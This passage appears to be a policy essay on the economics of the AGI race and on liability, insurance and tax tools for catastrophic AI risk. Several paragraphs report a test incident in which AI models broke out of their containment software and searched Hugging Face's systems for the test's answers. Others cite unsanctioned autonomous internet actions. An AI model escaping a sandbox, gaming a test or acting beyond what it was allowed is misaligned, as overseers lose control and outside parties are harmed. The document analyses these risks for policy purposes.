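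Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms there are. Extra resources can make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical size, because developers can spend on safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when the number is above it. The same billion dollars could therefore lower the risk in an industry of two labs and raise it in an industry of ten. Nobody knows what the critical size is for the actual industry.

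It is questionable to assume that the pool of money is fixed, because new labs often bring new money and investors have been adding to the total very quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that an industry spends $100 billion, of which 30% goes to safety and the rest to speed. New competitors then double the total and cut safety's share to 20%. Safety spending rises from $30 billion to $40 billion, but spending on speed rises from $70 billion to $160 billion. Whether the public is safer depends on how much safety work the faster pace requires, which can't be determined from the shares alone.

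### Releasing too early

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release a product rather than how much they spend on making it safe. Each of two firms can release now, or test first and release later. Testing may reveal a fault before the product reaches the public, but a firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it and the harm stops.

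We can put invented numbers into their model. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and the two are so similar that both are safe or neither is. A safe product earns $100 million in each of two periods if one firm has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs $100 million in liability. Firms that release together split the market and the liability equally. Testing takes one period and finds every fault.

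If both wait, there is a 45% chance that the products pass and the firms share $100 million, so each expects $22.5 million. If one releases alone and later keeps 80% of the market, it expects $26 million (45% of $180 million minus 55% of $100 million). The table shows one firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, when the first firm keeps a smaller share.

| Share the first firm keeps | Both wait | Release alone | Both release | Wait while the other releases | Result |
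| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 22.5 | 17 | 17.5 | 18 | Both wait |
| 70% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 13.5 | Each releases only if it expects the other to |
| 80% | 22.5 | 26 | 17.5 | 9 | Both release |

At 80%, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, they are in a coordination game, and Choi and colleagues call its bad outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. At 60%, there is no race. The product is equally dangerous in all three rows, and only the reward for being first differs.

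Firms also have more reason to release early when their products are more alike. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so a firm that waits will probably face a competitor with a working product later. This makes a head start worth more. The result is more worrying because most frontier models rely on similar methods.

Firms can also hurt their own profits by releasing too slowly. If testing is unreliable and the products are similar, a firm may learn most about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. Each firm would then like the other to go first, and both may wait even though they would earn more in total if both released. This hesitation helps the public if the possible harm is large enough and the later period doesn't count for far more than the earlier one, because the public is then best off when neither firm releases early.

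The model also shows how much a firm would have to pay for harm if its incentives were to match the public's. For a single firm, they match when

(harm − liability) / liability = consumer surplus / profit.

Consumer surplus is what customers gain from the product beyond what they pay. If the harm would be 100 and the surplus equals the profit, the right liability is 50. Charging the firm the full 100 would make it too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm while receiving only half the benefit. Even if courts could make a lab pay the right amount, that wouldn't stop two firms from racing, because each would still want the larger share that goes to whoever is first.

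The model has two limitations that matter a great deal for frontier AI. Firms in the model can't make their products safer by spending more, so it can't show competition cutting safety budgets. And its assumption that withdrawing a product ends the harm is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that has copied itself beyond its maker's control.

### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

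Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. The paper first appeared in 2025 under the title *The Suicide Region*. Two players, which could be labs or countries, can each deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the first player wins a prize worth V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the loser gets none of the prize, the expected results are

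- for the player that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player that waits: −(1 − π)D.

The difference between a player's payoffs from going first and going second is πV − I. D, the size of the disaster, cancels out because both players suffer the disaster whichever of them causes it.

Suppose, in invented units, that I is 9, π is 90% and D is 900. Going first beats going second once the prize is worth more than 10. But the deploying player can expect to gain overall only if the prize is worth more than 110, because it has to cover the cost of 9 and an expected loss of 90. If the prize is worth between 10 and 110, a player will deploy even though it expects to lose overall. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the disaster becomes ten times worse, the top of the range rises to 1,010, but players still start to deploy at 10.

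In Tan's model, a planner who cared about both players would count the loss of 900 twice and wait until the prize was worth 210. To make the players wait that long, the law would have to charge whoever deployed an unsafe system 1,800 on top of that player's own loss. When the loser gets nothing, the liability needed is 2D, twice the loss each side suffers. Since nobody could collect it after a global catastrophe, Tan suggests that players hand over money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan accepts that no company or country could hand over the full amount.

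Sharing the prize would also work. In the example, the loser would need to receive about 48% of it, which would leave little reason to race.

Tan's planner counts only the two players. If a disaster would also do 100,000 of harm to the rest of the world, the same reasoning gives a liability of 101,800 instead of 1,800. Counting benefits to the rest of the world would lower the figure, as consumer surplus does for Choi and colleagues. The right liability is below the total harm in their model and equal to the total harm to the two players in Tan's, but these results don't really conflict, because Tan leaves out everyone who might benefit without being in the race.

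### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Tan's result depends on the rival deploying if this lab doesn't. The right-hand column of the opening game shows this case. Deploying gives 5 − L and waiting gives −L, so deploying is better by 5 however large L is. In the left-hand column, where the rival waits, deploying gives 10 − L and waiting gives 0, so the better choice depends on the size of the disaster.

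A real lab isn't certain whether its rival will deploy. If L is above 10, it should deploy only if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is greater than (L − 10) / (L − 5). That threshold is 50% when L is 15 and 90% when L is 55. The prospect of a worse disaster therefore does restrain the labs, as long as each thinks the other might wait.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND (2025) reached a similar result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their game, the players choose whether to speed up, and they make that choice before the race has properly begun. As Tan summarises it, once the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first, the dilemma becomes a coordination game in which both sides can stably hold back. Tan replies that the race has already started and that each side should assume the other is accelerating. That claim is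 about how rivals will behave, not about the mathematics, and it could be true of only some pairs of rivals.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game affects what an agreement between labs would need. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains by breaking its promise even when it is sure that its rival will keep theirs, so an agreement needs penalties. In a coordination game, reliable inspection may be enough, because a lab that can see its rival waiting wants to wait too. But the more rivals a lab has, the harder it is to trust that all of them will wait. If a lab has four rivals and thinks that each will independently wait with 90% probability, the chance that all four do is only about 66%.

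L also depends on how bad the labs' leaders think a catastrophe would be for them. If they consider it twenty times as bad as winning is good, it counts as a loss of 200, and L passes 10 once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 5%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That estimate covers AI in general, not a single deployment, but a lab whose leaders shared it would have good reason to wait if it could trust the others to wait too.

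*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises different objections to the prisoner's dilemma argument that a country should race because racing is best whatever its opponents do. It says this argument overstates the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a country can't treat its opponents' choices as fixed when it decides whether to race.

Dropping out might also make the rival more careful. Suppose the expected loss is 15 when both labs rush and 8 when one deploys without pressure. If its rival is certain to deploy, a lab then gets 5 − 15 = −10 by deploying too and −8 by waiting. D no longer cancels out, and the lab should wait. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. The most important question the models leave open is probably whether competitors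 would do that or take the customers instead.

### Fewer labs or more

The two models lead to different policy recommendations. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a crowded industry dangerous, so mergers can help, and so can a cautious public project. Choi and colleagues suggest supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because cheap alternatives make it less valuable to be first. They also want universities to have more computing power so that AI systems become less alike. These measures could reduce the reward for being first but also add competitors, and neither group uses its model to compare the two effects.

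The opening game shows a weakness of mergers. When L is 8, a lab with no rivals still deploys, because it gains 10 − 8 = 2. If the two labs merge and the new company counts the losses of both sets of owners, it compares 10 with 16 and waits. Closing one lab wouldn't make the other wait. The remaining lab would have more time for safety work, but it would need some other reason to use that time.

Inspection also has mixed effects. Tan expects it to calm the players while AGI is far away, but to set off a sprint when one sees that the other has nearly built it. This fits the finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that information about rivals can increase danger. Tan would therefore combine inspection with a shared prize.

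Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that all of Tan's remedies need an outside body with the power to compel the players, and no such body exists for the whole world. Kapelko proposes a voluntary body that would help labs find deals to share data and computing power, charge a fee on each deal, and spend the money on safety research. The deals would speed up the race, so the research would have to improve safety by more than the deals reduce it. Kapelko concedes that the scheme fails if too much of the research also makes AI more capable, which is hard to rule out.

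It is uncertain how much the winner would take. Today's market isn't winner-takes-all, since several labs earn billions from competing models. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, notes that customers can also switch to cheaper open-weight models. But being first could become a bigger advantage if a lab's AI speeds up its work on the next model. OpenAI said in September that it had built what it calls an "automated research intern". Tan's assumption that the loser gets nothing doesn't fit the chatbot market well, though the labs may think they are approaching a situation where it holds.

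### The labs' requests for outside restraint

*Pacing the Frontier*, signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing that automation deliberately.

Their employers took up the subject in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Axios reported that executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow the race on their own and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest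 labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the wider industry was split over the idea. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Axios that people could find a way to scale the models safely through willpower.

By 30 November, the requests had become more specific, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop the next one. In Choi and colleagues' terms, that pause would reduce the first-mover advantage, because a lab couldn't immediately use its lead to gain a bigger one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI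 asked for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each lab proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold.

This is how we would expect labs in a prisoner's dilemma to behave. When L is 8, a rule that makes both labs wait improves each lab's result from −3 to 0, so a lab can want the rule while refusing to wait without it. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that firms may support calls for regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Purely selfish labs and labs that cared deeply about the public would both ask for the rule, so we can't tell from the requests which kind they are.

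Their lobbying is another reason for doubt. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A lab that expected little harm to itself, with L below 5 in our game, would oppose binding rules because they would cost it money, though a lab might also oppose a particular bill because it is badly written.

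Governments can enforce such rules, but they are racing too. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An American law could end a prisoner's dilemma between OpenAI and Anthropic without ending one between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, and that rivalry would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

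### Whether labs have cut safety work

The models predict that competition shortens safety work. To test that properly, we would need to compare the safety work each lab does with what it would have done without rivals, which nobody can observe. So we have to rely on individual episodes and insiders' accounts.

Some of the episodes fit the prediction well. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. The same month OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change. That clause almost exactly matches the mechanism that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described, and it is the clearest evidence here because it explicitly ties the change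 to a rival's behaviour.

Departures are harder to interpret. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, in May 2024 after both of its leaders resigned, but it said other teams would continue the work. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in a letter that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" but didn't attribute those pressures to competitors. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, directly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. People who resign over safety aren't a random sample of employees, though they know more than outsiders about how their companies make decisions.

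Money adds to the pressure. Mills reports that investors expect ever-better models to justify the labs' valuations, and that Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion to be spent on AI over five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that the leading companies should stop using their huge computing power to improve their models. A company that did so alone would have to explain to its shareholders why it was letting the others pass it.

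But competition can also improve safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety is often part of a product's quality. A business won't buy an AI agent that deletes its files, so labs compete to prevent that kind of accident. According to the paper, fierce competition should lead labs to spend considerably on preventing many types of accident. But it argues that labs neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. Customers can't easily tell whether a lab has done that research, and a lab gains little by preventing a disaster that would hurt its rivals just as much.

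OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is evidence against the strongest version of the racing theory. The company paused parts of its frontier-model development, although no law required it to and its rivals hadn't agreed to stop. It has also been working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Tan predicts that a limited disaster won't slow the race unless it changes what the players stand to gain or lose. This one may have changed those incentives, because the embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit fell on OpenAI alone. But the pause was only partial, and by early September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI.

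## Checking whether liability, insurance and taxes return the costs to the firm

The threat of a lawsuit restrains a lab only if a court would hold the lab responsible and the lab could pay the damages. Those conditions hold for many everyday harms but not for the largest ones. Economists and lawyers have therefore proposed compulsory insurance, taxes on the risk labs create, and changes to liability law.

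### What an injured person has to prove

Most American injury claims rest on negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. The judge Learned Hand defined reasonable care as taking any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a $1 million test would have removed a 1% chance of $500 million in damage. The test would have prevented $5 million in expected harm, so skipping it was negligent.

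*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that, in practice, courts mostly compare a company's behaviour with the best practice in its industry. This standard works poorly in a race, because if every lab skips the test to save a month, each can truthfully tell the court that it did what the others did.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A company that blasts rock, for example, pays for the cracks in the house next door even if it took every precaution. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, and the law professor Gabriel Weil wants them to add the training and release of the most advanced AI. A strictly liable lab has a reason to look for precautions that no court or competitor has thought of. It may also become too cautious if it has to pay for all the harm, as in Choi and colleagues'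 model.

Product liability falls between the two. The seller pays for injuries that a defect causes, but when the dispute is over design, American courts usually ask whether a reasonable safer design existed. They have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company.

Whichever rule applies, the victim usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has a 2% chance of a serious cyber attack without a lab's model and a 3% chance once criminals can use it. If an attack happens, there is a one-in-three chance that the model caused it. The hospital therefore gets nothing, although the lab caused a third of the expected damage. If the model had raised the chance of an attack to 5%, the probability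 that it caused the attack would be 60%, and the lab could owe damages for the whole attack. The hospital may also never find out which model the criminals used.

Contracts also limit what customers can recover from the labs. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Other labs offer similar terms. The labs promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but not against claims for deaths, discrimination or fraud. Large customers said they accepted terms they would refuse from any other supplier because only a few companies sell frontier models. These limits don't bind third parties such as Hugging Face, which haven't signed the contracts.

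### When the harm is larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when a company could do more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a lab has assets of $1 trillion and runs a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. But the lab can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A precaution that costs $30 billion and removes the risk would leave society $70 billion better off and the lab $20 billion worse off. The precaution would pay for itself only if the lab had more than $3 trillion in assets.

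Shavell also found that negligence can work better than strict liability here. Suppose the precaution only halves the risk, to 0.5%, and the lab has $4 trillion. The table shows what each choice costs the lab on average, in billions of dollars.

| | Buys the precaution | Doesn't buy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Strict liability** | 30 + 20 = 50 | 40 |
| **Negligence** | 30 | 40 |

A strictly liable lab still pays if the disaster happens despite the precaution, so spending $30 billion on the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $20 billion. Under negligence, a lab that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, so the same $30 billion reduces its expected liability by $40 billion. Negligence's advantage depends on the court knowing what reasonable care is, which is hard to know for a technology this new.

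Limited assets also make precautions slightly cheaper for a lab's shareholders, because if the lab goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety comes out of what its victims could have collected. But if the chance of bankruptcy is 1%, a dollar of safety still costs the shareholders 99 cents.

How far the problem applies to real labs depends on the size of the harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for the insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), examined a $20 billion liability because that is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay it easily, but in 2025 it might have bankrupted start-ups such as Anthropic. Anthropic has since grown, and the $131 billion Mowshowitz counted in October would cover the liability six times over. But it would cover little more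 than 1% of a $10 trillion loss, and the victims would have to share it with suppliers Anthropic owes.

Trout came to doubt that a shortage of assets is the main problem. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run their companies the same way even if the law made each hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. Trout puts more weight on the race, founders' overconfidence and the fact that one lab's safety research benefits its rivals. If that is right, making sure labs can pay won't be enough, and somebody will also have to inspect what they do.

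No court can award damages after human extinction, so even a lab with unlimited assets would expect to pay nothing for causing it. Any charge for that risk has to come before the harm occurs.

### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts charge a lab for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. Suppose a lab's carelessness creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $10 billion. The same carelessness has a one-in-five chance of first causing an accident that does $50 million of damage. If the court in that smaller case adds $50 billion in punitive damages, the lab's expected liability rises by a fifth of that, or $10 billion, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

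The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind. According to CSIS, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with their safety guardrails switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers. They did no substantial harm, so ordinary damages would probably be small. Under Weil's rule, the firm would also pay for the harm such models might have done. Courts might see similar cases fairly often. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported "autonomous, unsanctioned action on the live internet" in 10 of 122 safety tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

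American law does not yet support this use of punitive damages. Courts usually reserve them for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that courts would have to relax that rule. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the ratio in the example is a thousand to one. Supporters can point to a 1993 case in which the Court considered the harm that the defendant's conduct could have caused as well as the harm it did cause.

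Near-miss damages would be hard to set, because a jury that overestimated the chance of catastrophe tenfold would award ten times too much. They would also give labs a strong reason to hide small accidents. A law that Illinois passed in July 2026 helps by requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a lab that expected to owe $50 billion might be tempted to break it. Some catastrophes may also come without a smaller accident first. Even so, near-miss damages are the most direct way for courts to charge labs for the risk of extinction, because courts can collect them before a catastrophe and could not collect anything after an extinction.

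### Making shareholders pay more than their stake

The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a more radical remedy in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). They would keep limited liability for debts to lenders and suppliers, who can charge more for the risk or refuse to deal. But if a company injured strangers and couldn't pay, each shareholder would owe part of the shortfall, in proportion to their stake in the company.

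Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion collapses, owing its victims $500 billion more than it has, and its shareholders must cover the shortfall in proportion to their shares. A saver who had bought $1,000 of shares at that valuation would lose the $1,000 and owe another $333. A technology company that held 15% would owe $75 billion. Investors of that size would have a strong reason to ask about safety before putting in more money. Investors with no influence would still pay less for shares in a dangerous lab, which would make it more expensive for that lab to raise capital.

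The law professor Joseph Grundfest replied in 1992 that the shares would move to people whom American courts couldn't reach or who had little to lose. Hansmann and Kraakman had tried to deal with last-minute selling by charging whoever held the shares when managers first learned that large claims were likely, but that doesn't help if people who can't be made to pay already own them. Collecting $333 each from millions of savers would also be slow and expensive. Still, the idea has a precedent, since California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931. Such liability would help most when a disaster bankrupts a lab but leaves its large investors solvent. After a $10 trillion catastrophe, many of the investors might be bankrupt too.

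### What insurers will cover

Insurance could help, because an insurer that expects to pay for a lab's accidents can charge a dangerous lab more, inspect it or refuse to cover it. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the temptation to take less care once someone else will pay. Under Trout's framework in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the insurer's efforts to prevent losses can outweigh that temptation only if something, such as a lack of assets or a race, was already making the company too careless. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't customers, since customers can punish a company for smaller failures by leaving.

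Insurers are moving away from covering AI. CSIS reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from companies' policies. Over 60 insurers asked for such exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone suing it mentioned AI. Other insurers have permission to exclude AI but have not yet used it. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to.

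Insurers have good reasons to be nervous about covering AI. They can't easily see which models a customer uses or how carefully it uses them. Losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Their biggest problem is that many customers rely on the same few models.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers will claim each year, and the insurer can plan for a bill near $100 million. Now suppose all the customers use the same model, which fails for all of them at once in one year out of a hundred. The average bill is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing for 99 years and $10 billion in the other one. An insurer with $1 billion could cover the claims in the first case but would go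 bankrupt in the second.

The labs themselves have little insurance. According to CSIS, OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, while specialist AI insurers offer businesses at most $25 million to $50 million each. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. The money a captive sets aside is still the lab's own, so no outsider has a reason to check the lab's work.

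Anthropic gives its investors much the same warning. In a passage of its prospectus quoted by Nolan, it says that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. That is only 11% of the loss in the illustration of Shavell's problem above, and insurers also need that capital to cover hurricanes and car crashes.

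Much smaller losses can exceed a lab's insurance cover too. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't cover the full copyright settlement. The prospectus also discloses unlimited promises to cover other parties' losses. Those promises do return costs to Anthropic, at least while it has the money to keep them.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about a shortage of AI insurance "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is growing, as it did for cyber attacks. The cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers in that market competed on price and imposed weak security requirements. Insurers may also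 have helped finance the criminals by reimbursing ransoms. So even if Abraham and Sharkey are right that businesses will be able to buy AI insurance, it might not make the public safer.

CSIS mainly worries that businesses will adopt AI too slowly if they can't insure it. That is a different aim from making labs pay for harm. Cheap insurance would encourage a hospital to buy a chatbot, but the lab that made it would be no more careful than before unless the insurer could recover its losses from the lab.

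### Making labs buy insurance

A lab that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it voluntarily, because it would be buying protection for its victims. If the law requires insurance, the lab has to pay a premium every year, which it can lower by reducing the danger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites evidence from oil drilling, where the economist Judson Boomhower found that such requirements improved environmental outcomes.

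Trout warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve almost nothing. If the law made thousands of AI companies buy $100 million of general cover, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, the biggest labs would use captives (insurers they own themselves), and nobody would study the worst risks closely. Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes, for $2 billion or more each, and would ban captives. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. They would probably refuse to cover more than about $500 million.

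The government would then have to create an insurer. Trout would have it first encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and force existing insurers to offer joint cover if the labs didn't form one. With only a few labs to insure and billions at risk, the mutual could afford to employ specialists to inspect them. Because the labs would share its profits, they would all benefit when one of them became safer. But a single insurer might prefer to keep safety standards low if courts judged negligence by industry practice, since higher standards would make its customers easier to sue. Trout therefore favours strict liability alongside the insurance requirement.

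The weak point is the size of the policy. With a 1% chance of disaster, a $2 billion policy gives the insurer an expected loss of $20 million, while the public's expected loss in the earlier example was $100 billion. No insurer would demand a $30 billion precaution to save $20 million. Trout replies that labs' safety efforts probably stop increasing once the amount at stake passes some level, and that inspections designed to prevent insurable disasters should also prevent some that nobody could insure. The second argument is more convincing, because a lab that learns to contain its models is safer against both a $1 billion break-in and something much worse.

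### The nuclear precedent

The United States met a similar problem with nuclear power. Private insurers wouldn't cover a reactor accident on terms the electricity companies could pay, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act. It pays for an accident in layers:

- The plant's own insurance pays first, up to about $500 million.
- All the reactor operators then contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. They pay only after an accident has happened, and they pay even if it happened at someone else's plant.
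- Above that, the industry owes nothing more. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

The public therefore carries the top layer, either as taxpayers or, if Congress doesn't pay, as victims. The industry layer is the most attractive part of the scheme because it gives every operator a reason to worry about the most careless one. If six labs had to share a $30 billion layer equally, an accident at any of them could cost each of the others $5 billion.

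The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance like that required of nuclear plant operators. CSIS describes a version that 37 co-authors from insurers, labs and research groups outlined in July 2026. It would combine about $500 million of private cover with an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal layer of cover above the pool, but wait for better data on losses before setting it up.

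Critics call the public layer a subsidy. The cap on what the industry owes also makes the judgment-proof problem part of the law, since labs would not have to pay for damage above it. A $30 billion pool would cover 0.3% of a $10 trillion disaster. Supporters can answer that victims would get even less from a bankrupt lab. Labs could also be required to fund the public layer. Trout has suggested that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge each lab a premium based on its risk.

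The nuclear model also fits AI less well than it may seem. America has roughly a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, and a meltdown is easy to identify. A faulty AI model might cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, followed by years of argument over whether they were one event. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether a $1.4 billion loss counted as an act of war. An AI scheme would have to define a catastrophe in advance and name someone to declare it.

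### Taxing the danger

A government premium for uninsurable harm is very close to a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it imposes on others. In the earlier example, the government could charge the lab $100 billion, the expected harm, and drop the charge if the lab bought the $30 billion precaution, so the lab would buy it. Unlike a court, a tax authority can collect before the disaster, so in principle the tax works even for extinction. But setting the tax also requires knowing the probability of disaster. If the true chance were 0.1% rather than 1%, the right tax would be $10 billion and the precaution would be a waste of money.

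*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives two reasons to tax AI besides discouraging harm. Taxes can compensate the people who bear the costs, such as workers and the neighbours of data centres, and they can pay for the inspectors that other rules require. Most of the American proposals do more for these purposes than for safety. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. A careful lab and a reckless lab of the same size would pay the same amount, so the tax would give the reckless lab no reason to become more careful. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment.

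A tax changes behaviour best when officials can measure the thing they want less of. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, which meters already record. Officials have no similar way to measure the chance that a lab will lose control of a model. A tax on computing power would be a rough substitute, but it would also fall on safety research, and companies might move their computers abroad. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes are a suitable response to violations of rights, such as discrimination. However, governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and the US Senate can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need sixty votes.

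Disagreement about the danger causes a further problem, which *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses with a model. In the model, a developer can release a product to everyone or try it on a limited number of people first, and the government can tax the developer for any harm that follows. This tax leads to the right decision if the developer and the government agree about the risk, but it may not if they disagree.

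Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would earn $100 million and might do $2 billion of harm. The government thinks the chance of harm is 10%, so it expects a loss of $200 million. The developer thinks the chance is 1% and expects to pay $20 million in tax. Although it has agreed to pay for all the harm, it releases the product because it sincerely expects things to go well.

An advance tax of $200 million, based on the government's own estimate, would stop that release. It is much less good at getting the developer to run a trial of the right size. In the model, the number of people in a developer's trial is

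κ × (αΛN / κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

N is the whole population, and κ is the number of users that guarantees a clear result. α, which is between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of a result rises with the size of the trial. Λ is the later gain the result may make possible, relative to the cost of exposing one more user now. When α is one half, a developer with twice the Λ runs a trial four times as large.

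Optimistic developers have a higher Λ because they expect the trial to end in a profitable release. The right tax therefore depends on how optimistic each developer is, which the government can't observe. If the government asked, every developer would claim to be worried, because optimists would owe more tax. Under a single rate, the most optimistic developers run trials that are too large and the least optimistic run trials that are too small.

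Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users in a trial, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results. To do this, the regulator needs only its own estimate of the risk. The policy also works under limited liability, whereas a tax on actual harm doesn't. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave only selected users access to its Mythos model.

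The model treats the regulator's beliefs as correct, so limits set by an overly pessimistic regulator will keep good products off the market. The model also assumes that harm grows with the number of users. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, before the public was involved, so a limit on users would not have prevented it. A regulator worried about such accidents would need rules for the laboratory as well as for the release.

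### American and European law in late 2026

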